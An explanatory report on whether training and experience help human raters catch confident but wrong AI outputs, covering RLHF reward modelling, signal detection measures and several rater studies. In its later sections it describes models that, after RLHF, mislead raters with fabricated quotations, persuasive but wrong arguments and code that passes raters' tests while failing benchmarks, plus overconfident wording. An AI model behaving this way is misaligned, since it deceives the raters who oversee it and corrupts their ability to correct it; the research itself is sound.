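# Whether training and experience help raters catch confident but wrong AI outputs

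## What raters do and why confident errors matter

Companies that develop AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called raters to judge what the models write. Many papers call them annotators or evaluators. Companies use some ratings to evaluate a model and others to train it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that a predictor of human ratings scores highly. This lets developers train for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness. But when a rater approves a mistake, training can reinforce it.

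Confident errors, meaning wrong outputs stated without any sign of doubt, are harder to catch than hedged ones. A rater who reads "probably 1867, though worth checking" knows to check the date, but may not think to if the output gives only "1867". It therefore matters to anyone who hires raters, teaches them or relies on their verdicts whether those with more training, knowledge or experience catch more of these errors than novices do.

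AI systems now supply much of the feedback that once came only from people, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on RLHF, and developers have shifted effort towards tasks where a program can check the answer. Outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models. People still contribute to training, though. OpenAI's July 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6 lists material from "human trainers" among the model's training data.

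### From a rating to a reward

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and a model writes two answers. Answer A gives the date as 17 November 1867 and adds a sentence about the ceremony. Answer B gives the year as 1869, "probably in November". The right year is 1869. The rater has more comparisons waiting and doesn't look up the date. The rater finds A more precise and better written, and picks it.

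Rating work typically takes this form. Raters can also score one output at a time, say from 1 to 5, but developers mostly train on comparisons. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The developer usually buys the comparisons from a vendor, agrees on detailed written instructions with the vendor, and receives the data in weekly batches. A contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks, and the developer expects to discard more of the data from early batches than from later ones.

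Two features of such data matter for errors. First, the winning answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, so a rater who faces two wrong answers may still have to choose one. Second, the rater's doubt tends to be lost. Anthropic's early interface let raters mark a slight or a strong preference on an eight-point scale with no middle, but the reward model was trained only on which answer won. A rater who leaned hesitantly towards the 1867 answer would have had the same effect on training as one who was sure of it.

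The reward model is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Developers fit these numbers to the raters' choices with a formula that dates from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Training on each recorded choice raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, so in the canal example the wrong answer gains. The reward model receives the two texts and the verdict, but not the rater's reasons or any note that nobody checked the date. Training can therefore also raise the scores of other answers that share whatever sets A apart from B, such as the exact day or the missing "probably", even if those answers are about quite different things.

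In the last step, the developer trains the language model itself. The model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, with a weight usually written β, limits how far the model departs from its original version.

One careless rating among many thousands hardly matters here, but a habit that raters share can matter a lot, as a simplified example shows. Suppose raters compare a hundred pairs like the canal one, each with an assertive wrong answer and a hedged right one, and pick the wrong answer 60 times. The best-fitting reward model then scores the assertive answers higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. If the language model was equally likely to write either kind at the start, and β is 0.1, the optimum of the training objective makes wrong answers about 58 times as likely as right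 ones, because the objective raises the raters' odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β, which is ten here. If the raters had picked the wrong answer 40 times, right answers would be about 58 times as likely as wrong ones. Actual training may not reach that optimum, and actual answers differ in many ways at once. Still, a fairly modest change in how often raters catch confident errors could determine whether training makes the model more or less likely to produce them.

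Developers also repeat this loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says that developers using RLHF in production keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Raters who come after the canal rater will judge answers from a model that earlier ratings helped to shape.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves it, and what reward it earns in training. Establishing correctness typically takes experts without a time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale, so developers collect quicker human ratings and then train on a cheaper imitation of those ratings. The 1867 answer is incorrect but does well on the other two measures. Wen and colleagues report that this kind of training made wrong answers more convincing to people. The ICLR Blogposts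 article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious faults in the study's training set-up but accepts that the incentive to mislead exists. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that raters judge longer and more complex outputs with each generation of models, and that the mistakes they make under time pressure are carried into the next system.

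### What it takes to check an output

The canal date is a factual error, a statement that conflicts with the world or with a source the answer relies on. The sentence itself shows no sign of the error. To catch it, the rater has to notice that the date is a separate claim, decide to check it, and find a source that isn't derived from the model's answer. This may take half a minute for a date, but a long answer may contain thirty such claims, and a rater who has time to check only four must guess which four. In medicine or law, finding a source also takes knowledge of the field, since the rater has to tell a current guideline from a superseded one.

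Subtle bugs are faults in code that runs and gives the right result on most inputs. For example, a function might identify leap years by checking whether the year is divisible by 4. It is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 1900 and 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A rater who tests the function on a dozen recent years will see only correct results. To find the bug, the rater must either know the calendar rule and check the code against it, or think to try an unusual input. Raters can run code, which they can't do with prose, but a passed test is evidence only about the inputs tested, and choosing inputs that might break a program is a separate skill.

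A persuasive but false argument can be even harder to check, because every sentence in it may be true. Suppose a model argues that a new bus lane reduced congestion, and cites a real 12% fall in journey times in the month after the lane opened. If schools also closed for summer that month, the fall does not show that the lane reduced congestion, and a rater who looks up the 12% will find only that the figure is correct. The rater has to identify the conclusion, ask what else could explain the evidence, and consider what the answer has left out. Other arguments rest on selected or invented quotations, which a rater can catch only by checking the original text, including the passages around the quoted lines. Wen and colleagues describe some arguments with errors in causal reasoning and others with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence.

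Catching errors covers looking things up, testing and reasoning. There is little reason to assume that someone who is good at one of these is good at the others, or that a course that improves one will improve the rest.

### What counts as experience

People speak of "experienced raters" and may mean any of four things by it.

A rater with subject knowledge may spot an error without deciding to check for one. A historian of Egypt, for example, might stop at the date 1867 immediately. This is valuable when time is short, but it helps only within the rater's subject. The same historian may have no advantage in judging the leap-year function, and might even approve it more readily if a professional habit of trusting clear prose carries over.

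Raters can also be instructed in the rating task itself. The developer's guidelines explain what the scale means and how to weigh truth against style when they conflict. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, points to OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose training recipe became the standard one. Those instructions give pages of guidance on ranking answers by whether they are helpful, truthful and harmless. Instruction could lead the canal rater to look up dates. It could also just make the rater more suspicious of everything, and so more likely to flag correct answers as well as wrong ones.

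Practice with feedback means judging an output and then learning whether the judgement was right. Rating work doesn't automatically provide this, because raters comparing outputs aren't given the correct answer. The rater who picked the 1867 answer moves on to the next pair without learning whether that choice was right. If a supervisor does send comments, the rater may learn only that colleagues chose differently, and several colleagues can make the same mistake.

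Time on the job means months worked or items rated. Raters become familiar with the interface and with how a particular model writes, but they get feedback only if someone has arranged for it.

Subject knowledge, instruction, feedback, and time spent rating vary independently. A physician who has just started rating has subject knowledge but none of the other three. Someone who has rated chatbot answers for three years may have had a good deal of instruction but almost no feedback on whether their ratings were correct. Each factor might affect error detection differently. Knowledge could make errors visible, instruction could change what the rater looks for, feedback could correct bad habits, and time could make habits, good or bad, quicker and more settled. "Experts" and "novices" usually differ in several of these factors at once, so comparing them usually cannot show which one made the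 difference.

### Two expectations about practice

One plausible view is that raters improve with training and experience. Language models repeat certain kinds of mistake, and a rater who has already seen fifty invented citations knows to check the next one. Experience also makes checking faster, since someone who knows which databases to open can verify four claims in the time a beginner spends on one. Training can warn raters that a confident tone is no evidence of truth, which newcomers may need to hear and which takes little time to explain. On this view, rating resembles proofreading or code review, where few people would choose a beginner. The argument is strongest when raters find out which of their verdicts were wrong and when next month's errors resemble last month's.

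The rival expectation is that raters learn shortcuts and come to trust the model. Researchers in aviation and medicine have long worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes discounting information that contradicts the machine in its definition. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the usual division into errors of commission, when a person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. Approving the 1867 answer is close to an error of commission. A rater can make an error of omission when a second AI system lists possible faults in an answer and the rater checks only for those.

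There are several reasons to expect this of raters in particular. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that independent checking takes attention and that people skip it more when they are under mental load. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists who work with AI, cites earlier research that people go along with a system more when they trust it above their own judgement, and that the difficulty of verifying an output may also contribute. All of these conditions apply to a rater working outside their own field on a fluent answer with thirty claims.

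High accuracy also gives raters little reason to check carefully. If 95 of 100 answers are correct, a careful rater will find nothing wrong with most of them, and someone who approves everything unread will still be right 95 times. Unless someone measures how raters handle the other five, the careless rater will look nearly as good and finish much sooner. Repeatedly training the model on ratings may add to the problem. Errors that raters reliably reject should become rarer in the model's next version, while those they approve remain, so an experienced rater's sense of what a mistake looks like can go out of date.

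One serious objection to applying the cockpit findings to raters is that automation bias research mostly concerns people who take a machine's advice while deciding something else, such as a diagnosis. A rater's whole task is to judge the machine's output, which ought to put the rater on guard, perhaps too much so. Distrusting a reliable system is also a failure, which researchers call disuse, and a rater who has learned to reject every assertive answer will throw out many good ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance as typically unintentional, the result of trust that does not match what the system can do.

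Both expectations could hold for the same person, who might get better at spotting familiar errors while checking less for new ones. Both also imply that raters will speed up with practice, so faster work by experienced raters doesn't show whether they catch more errors. Testing that requires having them judge outputs already known to be right or wrong.

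## How to measure whether a rater catches errors

An auditor can measure a rater's hit rate and false alarm rate by testing the rater on outputs already known to be right or wrong. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater flags as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the rater flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a rater can get a 100% hit rate by flagging everything or a 0% false alarm rate by flagging nothing.

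Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, turns the two numbers into one measure of skill and another of caution. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its later uses. To apply it to rating, suppose that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the rater, who flags the answer if the suspicion passes a certain level. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average. But a smooth wrong answer may arouse less than a clumsy correct one, so no level separates the two groups perfectly. The measures are:

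d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation to the right, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(10%) is about −1.28. Excel's function for z is NORMSINV.

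Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between a rater's average suspicion of wrong answers and their average suspicion of correct ones. At 0, the rater can't tell wrong answers from correct ones. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the rater starts flagging answers, measured from the midpoint between those two averages. A positive c means the rater leans towards approving answers, and a negative c means they lean towards flagging them.

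### Telling skill from suspicion

A hypothetical rater flags 40% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. The z values are about −0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is 1.03. The rater then takes one of two training courses. The first warns at length that models make things up, and afterwards the rater flags 55% of wrong answers and 18% of correct ones. The second teaches the rater how to check claims, and afterwards the rater flags 60% of wrong answers and still only 10% of correct ones. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

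| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct answers flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 40 | 90 |
| After the warning course | 55% | 18% | 1.04 | 0.39 | 55 | 162 |
| After the checking course | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 60 | 90 |

Someone who looked only at hit rates would conclude that both courses worked. But the warning course left sensitivity almost exactly where it was. It made the rater readier to flag, and the 15 extra errors caught came with 72 extra false alarms. A manager could probably have got the same result by telling the rater to flag more. The checking course added 20 errors caught and no false alarms. (The criterion also falls in that row, although the rater flags correct answers no more often than before. Wrong answers now arouse more suspicion, which moves the midpoint from which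 c is measured.)

Simpler scores are misleading here. The rater judges 85% of the answers correctly before training and 87% after the checking course, but would score 90% by approving everything unread. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate is also misleading, because the warning course raises that difference from 30 to 37 points. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that both scores mix sensitivity with bias.

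A more suspicious rater can still be useful if someone checks the flagged answers afterwards. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists learned to examine all images with a low threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. Without that second check, a company that trains a model on the warned rater's verdicts will penalise 162 good answers along with the 55 bad ones.

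Researchers mistook suspicion for skill when evaluating *Bad News*, a browser game that teaches people about misinformation by having them spread it. Early evaluations found that players trusted false headlines less after playing. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a later reanalysis that separated skill from bias. In all but two cases, it found that players had become more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling true from false.

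One of the exceptions, a study of 1,002 people in India, used one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues tested 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. A few other recent experiments have found small gains in discrimination, so the game may improve it, but much less than the early results suggested. Anyone who tests raters before and after a course should swap the two sets of items for half of the raters.

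A rater's d′ is independent of the rater's caution only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for wrong and correct answers. Auditors can't check this from yes-or-no flags, but they can avoid relying on this assumption by asking raters how sure they are that each answer is wrong, on a scale of several points. They then treat each point on the scale as a possible threshold, plot the resulting hit rates against the false alarm rates, and measure the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

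It is also the chance that a rater who sees a wrong and a correct answer side by side will identify the wrong one. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, that chance is 77% for a d′ of 1.03 and 86% for a d′ of 1.53. This measure suits the paired comparisons of RLHF, although raters there choose the better answer overall.

Small tests cause another problem, because z is infinite if a rater catches every error. A common remedy is to add 0.5 each to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the counts of wrong and correct answers. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

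### Planted errors and natural ones

All of these measures require the auditor to know which answers are wrong. The auditor can make sure of this by planting errors, for instance by changing 1869 to 1867 in a correct answer about the Suez Canal. Researchers who study AI critiques insert bugs into code for the same reason. Planting errors also lets the auditor know how many there are and vary their size and type.

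But planted errors test only the kinds of mistakes that the person planting them thinks of. Altering dates and doses shows how well raters check dates and doses, but not how well they catch a misleading argument in which every sentence is true. A planted error may also clash with the text around it, which makes it easier to spot. And if the original answer contained an unnoticed mistake, a rater who flags it is marked as raising a false alarm.

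At work, raters face natural errors, the ones models make without being told to. To test raters on these, the auditor first needs experts to find them, which is slow. If 5% of answers are wrong, the experts must check about 2,000 answers to collect 100 errors. The bigger difficulty is that the auditor can count only the errors somebody found. If a persuasive mistake gets past both the experts and the raters, it is left out of the calculation, and everyone's hit rate looks better than it is.

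Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested whether people checking an AI's scores would catch planted errors. The AI system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of EduPanel's scores by two points or more. They told participants that EduPanel could be wrong, but not that they had changed any scores.

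The researchers counted an agreement mark of 1 or 2 as a catch. The experts caught the 26 planted errors 44% of the time and wrongly objected to correct scores 10% of the time. The formulas above give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, not far from the invented rater's values before training. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of those that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. Four points is the whole length of the scale, so the experts failed to object almost half the time even when EduPanel appeared to give the lowest score where the highest was correct, or the reverse. Because the catch rate depends on the size of the errors, whoever plants them can raise or lower the overall rate by choosing bigger or smaller ones.

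Experts who spotted an error often left their own score unchanged. They revised 21% of their scores where they had seen a planted error and 17% where EduPanel was about right. Some may have had nothing to revise because they had already scored the video correctly. But an auditor who recorded only the final scores would have had little idea which errors each expert had noticed, so it is safer to ask raters directly whether they see an error.

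The 44% may not apply to chatbot answers. Unlike a rater reading a new answer, the experts had already formed their own opinion of each video, and the researchers had excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge. Both should have made the errors easier to catch. But teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other.

The share of errors in a test also matters, because people miss more of what they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose sharply, but their sensitivity did not reliably change.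 Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The experiments also involved searching images rather than reading text.

If raters behave similarly, a test in which half the answers are wrong will exaggerate the share of errors they catch at work. The invented rater with a d′ of 1.03 might naturally use a criterion of 0 in such a test and would then catch about 70% of errors, but would catch only 40% with the criterion of 0.77 in the table.

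Mixing a few planted errors into ordinary work avoids this, but may change what raters look for. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for a T or an O, both rare. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra screens with a planted target and gave feedback after each one. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter in the ordinary screens, but not the other.

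Airports similarly monitor screeners by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If a rating operation planted wrong dates every week, its raters might well get better at catching wrong dates, and the operation might well mistake this for a general improvement. It would do better to plant the kinds of mistakes its model actually makes, about as rarely as they really occur, and also have experts check a sample of unaltered answers.

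### When the reference labels are incomplete

People who check unaltered answers to produce reference labels, the verdicts that a study treats as true, can also miss errors. The narrator of one video in the EduPanel study said that DNA replicates during Prophase I, an early stage of meiosis, but it replicates before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. EduPanel caught the mistake, but a study that treated the experts' consensus as the truth would have counted that as a false alarm.

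In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and split them into short passages. In a first pass, medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers looked for errors. When two of them judged the same passage, they agreed 85% of the time, but nearly all of this was agreement that nothing was wrong. Both saw an error in only 2% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15.

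The researchers next asked GPT-5 to act as an AI judge and look for errors in the same passages. They ended up with 834 passages to settle:

- 402 on which the annotators disagreed with one another
- 389 that only the AI judge had flagged
- 35 from answers that a model had written with instructions to include an error, which neither the annotators nor the AI judge then found
- 8 that annotators had flagged and the AI judge had not

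Two kinds of adjudicator then decided whether each passage contained an error. The medical experts were general practitioners who answered from their own knowledge. The fact-checkers had passed a skills test and had to look for a published source. Both could read comments from the annotators and the AI judge.

| Who was compared | Same verdict | Only the adjudicator saw an error | Only the annotator or AI judge saw an error |
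|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators and medical experts | 27% | 70% | 3% |
| Annotators and fact-checkers | 32% | 64% | 5% |
| AI judge and medical experts | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| AI judge and fact-checkers | 77% | 14% | 9% |

In almost all their disagreements with the adjudicators, the annotators had approved passages that the adjudicators then called wrong. The AI judge did better, but it also missed errors more often than it flagged correct passages as wrong.

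The 70% is not a general miss rate, because passages reached the adjudicators only when something suggested an error. Of these, 389 were included because every annotator had approved them but the AI judge had not. Nobody adjudicated a random sample of the passages that everyone had approved, so the number of errors remaining among those is unknown. An auditor who wants a true miss rate has to include such a sample.

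Some of the gap also comes from the instructions. The first-pass guidelines told annotators to expect most passages to be accurate and said they need not verify references. Adjudicators knew that earlier reviewers had raised concerns. The medical experts' instructions counted a citation of a nonexistent publication as a minor error.

The comments also influenced the verdicts. Medical experts reported an error in 65% of their judgements before considering the comments and in another 20% afterwards. One doctor first approved a passage that named ulcerative colitis as a cause of greasy stools. The AI judge objected that the disease is limited to the colon. After reading this, the doctor called the passage a major error and explained that fat is absorbed further up the gut. That looks like a correction, but a convincing wrong comment might have changed the verdict just as easily.

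The adjudicators didn't always agree either. Medical experts and fact-checkers gave the same verdict 73% of the time. When two medical experts judged the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time. But nearly every verdict in this pool was "error", so they were likely to agree by chance, and their alpha was only 0.05. In one case, a chatbot had written that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. A fact-checker called this an error after finding no support for it on the websites of major clinics, while a medical expert considered it a possible complication for some patients.

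Reference labels can greatly change a detector's measured accuracy. If the reference includes only passages on which all annotators agreed, it contains six errors, and 2% of the AI judge's flags are correct. With the medical experts' verdicts added, 90% of its flags are correct. Against those fuller labels, individual annotators caught 21% of errors and the AI judge caught 71%. The judge had an advantage because its flags had helped determine which passages the experts saw, but new runs of the same judge still typically caught 67%.

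Cecil and Freedman also had annotators score each answer as a whole. When an answer had one or two passages and every passage contained an error, the most common overall score was "fully accurate." Raters in RLHF usually judge whole answers, so their scores may be a poor measure of which errors they would find if they checked the text piece by piece.

An appendix breaks the results down by the annotators' background. Against the medical experts' labels, AI researchers caught 37% of errors, students 22% and medical professionals 12%. The figures are nearly the same against the fact-checkers' labels. These results are not enough to conclude that medical training makes people worse at catching errors, because each group had only six to eight members and the groups judged different passages, which were not randomly assigned. The AI researchers and students also had to find at least one source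 for every answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew. Looking things up may have mattered more than knowing the subject, but researchers would have to give everyone the same passages and the same sourcing requirement to find out.

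## How assertive and persuasive answers get past raters

A rater who doesn't look things up has to judge an answer by how it reads. To measure how many errors get through as a result, researchers have changed the wording of answers or trained models to win approval. The two most complete experiments date from 2023 and 2024. The models they used are long out of date, but the findings are about human readers, who change more slowly.

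### Assertive wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They added instructions to many of the requests. One was to answer assertively and persuasively, as if the model knew the topic very well, and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two others were to use technical language and to use words a child would understand. Crowd workers saw the answers but not the instructions.

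The experiment covered 1,500 outputs. One group of crowd workers scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked which of seven kinds of error it contained, and a third scored how assertive and how complex it was. The authors also labelled 300 of the outputs themselves, because the instructions might have changed how many mistakes the models made. The table leaves out refusals. "Inconsistency" means misstating something in the request, such as a detail of the article to be summarised.

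| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

By the authors' count, the cautious answers contained the fewest factual errors, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Yet the crowd workers flagged them most often and flagged the assertive answers, which contained the most errors, least often. Even if every flag was right, the crowd workers caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive answers (2.2 divided by 24.6), compared with 21% in answers written without an instruction and 57% in cautious ones. They reported factual errors at similar rates in technical answers (4.4%) and simple ones (5.1%).

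The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The people who proposed the hypothesis also made the reference labels, which they describe as not strictly unbiased. If they divided the 300 outputs evenly, each kind of instruction had at most about 60, so the 12.5% and 24.6% probably represent about 6 and 14 wrong answers.

The crowd workers also worked quickly. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes on each pair, to read two answers and check each for seven kinds of error. Haste may explain some of their apparent trust in assertive answers.

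An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how tone could affect a judgement about facts. The researchers mixed in answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were off topic but not necessarily false, and workers had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still reported more factual errors in these answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of an answer and let it influence every other judgement. If so, raters could miss errors in an answer that makes a good first impression.

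Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores, at 0.68 (1 would be a perfect correlation). This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises scores, since better answers may also tend to be more assertive. The hidden instructions are better evidence. Asking for assertiveness raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious answers scored worst. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusing a request lowered scores more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did.

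If raters reward assertiveness, RLHF should make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF. It was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when raters scored the two equally for quality. But the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that RLHF was the cause.

All the raters in this study were crowd workers, and the study compared them only with the authors. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers suggest that trained raters with incentives for accuracy might reduce the problem, but they didn't test this.

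An assertive tone can be a poor guide to whether a model is likely to be right. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) examined explanations that GPT-4o wrote about whether political claims were true, comparing the assertiveness of each with an estimate of the model's own certainty. The two were only weakly related. GPT-4o tended to write as if it were sure even when it was not, and readers' impressions followed the wording.

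The problem also occurs in other languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs, English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of a model's reply, like "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

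The same participants also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers may take them as politeness. Asking models to hedge to get raters to check more may therefore work in one language but not in another.

Rathi and colleagues also point out that people tend to rely even more on plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt, than on emphatic ones. The wrong Suez Canal date in the first section was stated plainly. Removing words like "definitely" from a model's answers would not make such an error easier to notice.

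The participants saw no complete answers, so the experiment measures their willingness to check, not whether they would have spotted a mistake. The researchers selected them for their command of two languages and compared languages rather than levels of knowledge, so it is still unclear whether a geographer, or someone who knew how often models are wrong, would have relied on the replies less.

### Persuasive arguments and programs

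Arguments can mislead raters in a way that tone alone can't, because they give raters reasons to agree. The fullest test is by Wen and colleagues, who compared raters' verdicts on models before and after RLHF.

In the question-answering task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand English words). Raters could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide, so they had to choose which parts to check. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a competition-style problem. Raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs.

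The researchers hired 45 native English speakers for question answering through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For programming, they hired 20 people with Python experience, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students. Each rater first judged ten warm-up items. The researchers then dropped those who did very badly, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and programmers who cheated or wrote careless tests. That left 35 raters for question answering and 10 for programming.

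The raters also earned more for correct verdicts. A verdict on an answer paid $3 if correct and $1.50 if wrong. For programs, a verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong.

Wen and colleagues ran RLHF with three rewards, two for question answering and one for programming. One question-answering reward model was trained to imitate human verdicts on arguments of the same kind. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. A program earned the programming reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

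The raters didn't know which version of a model had written each output, and none of them judged the same question twice. RLHF considerably changed the raters' verdicts but barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | After RLHF | All verdicts mistaken, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
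| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper calls the share of wrong outputs that raters approved the false positive rate. The hit rate is the share they caught, and for the programmers it fell from about 70% to 52%. With the general reward, about half of the models' answers were correct, so raters who got 48.2% of verdicts wrong did little better than guessing. They had probably become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as well as more likely to approve.

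Raters put in at least as much effort in the later condition, so laziness doesn't explain the change. Those judging answers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the later version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the raters with each question-answering reward and for 90% of those who judged programs, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people.

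The raters' comments help explain why they approved wrong answers. The original question-answering model sometimes argued for one option and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake obvious. After RLHF, it argued consistently for one option and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with long made-up quotations full of names and sums of money, and the rater accepted the answer because of the statistics. In other cases, it quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so checking that the quotation was genuine would have reassured a rater. The model's faults in causal reasoning also became harder to see.

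Programs got past raters in a different way. After RLHF, the model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading the code and relied on tests. An incorrect program could then pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one pair, the original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test. The RLHF model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but all of the rater's. The RLHF model's programs also contained fewer of the mistakes raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

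The programming result is perhaps more worrying for someone running a rating operation. The raters sensibly looked for common mistakes and then tried a few simple inputs. The reward imitated part of this routine, and RLHF produced programs that passed the raters' checks. Teaching every rater the same short checklist might create the same weakness if their verdicts were then used in training.

### How much of the result survives criticism

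The ICLR Blogposts article on this study found that the question-answering model could rarely have learned to give correct answers. The model was a version of Llama 2, which can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so long stories had to be shortened, but the researchers' training code cut each one to about 480. The article used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough to answer the questions. The reward models didn't see the stories at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it.

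The critics then repaired the general-reward version. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. When they put the missing-information problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it didn't fall as the reward increased, unlike when they reran the original code. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

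The programming task had less serious faults. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read. The critics examined this task only briefly.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters often can't check a long source either. The critics reply that the paper doesn't mention this choice, and that a developer would normally treat this kind of truncation as a bug. The critics' argument is stronger, so the study is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead.

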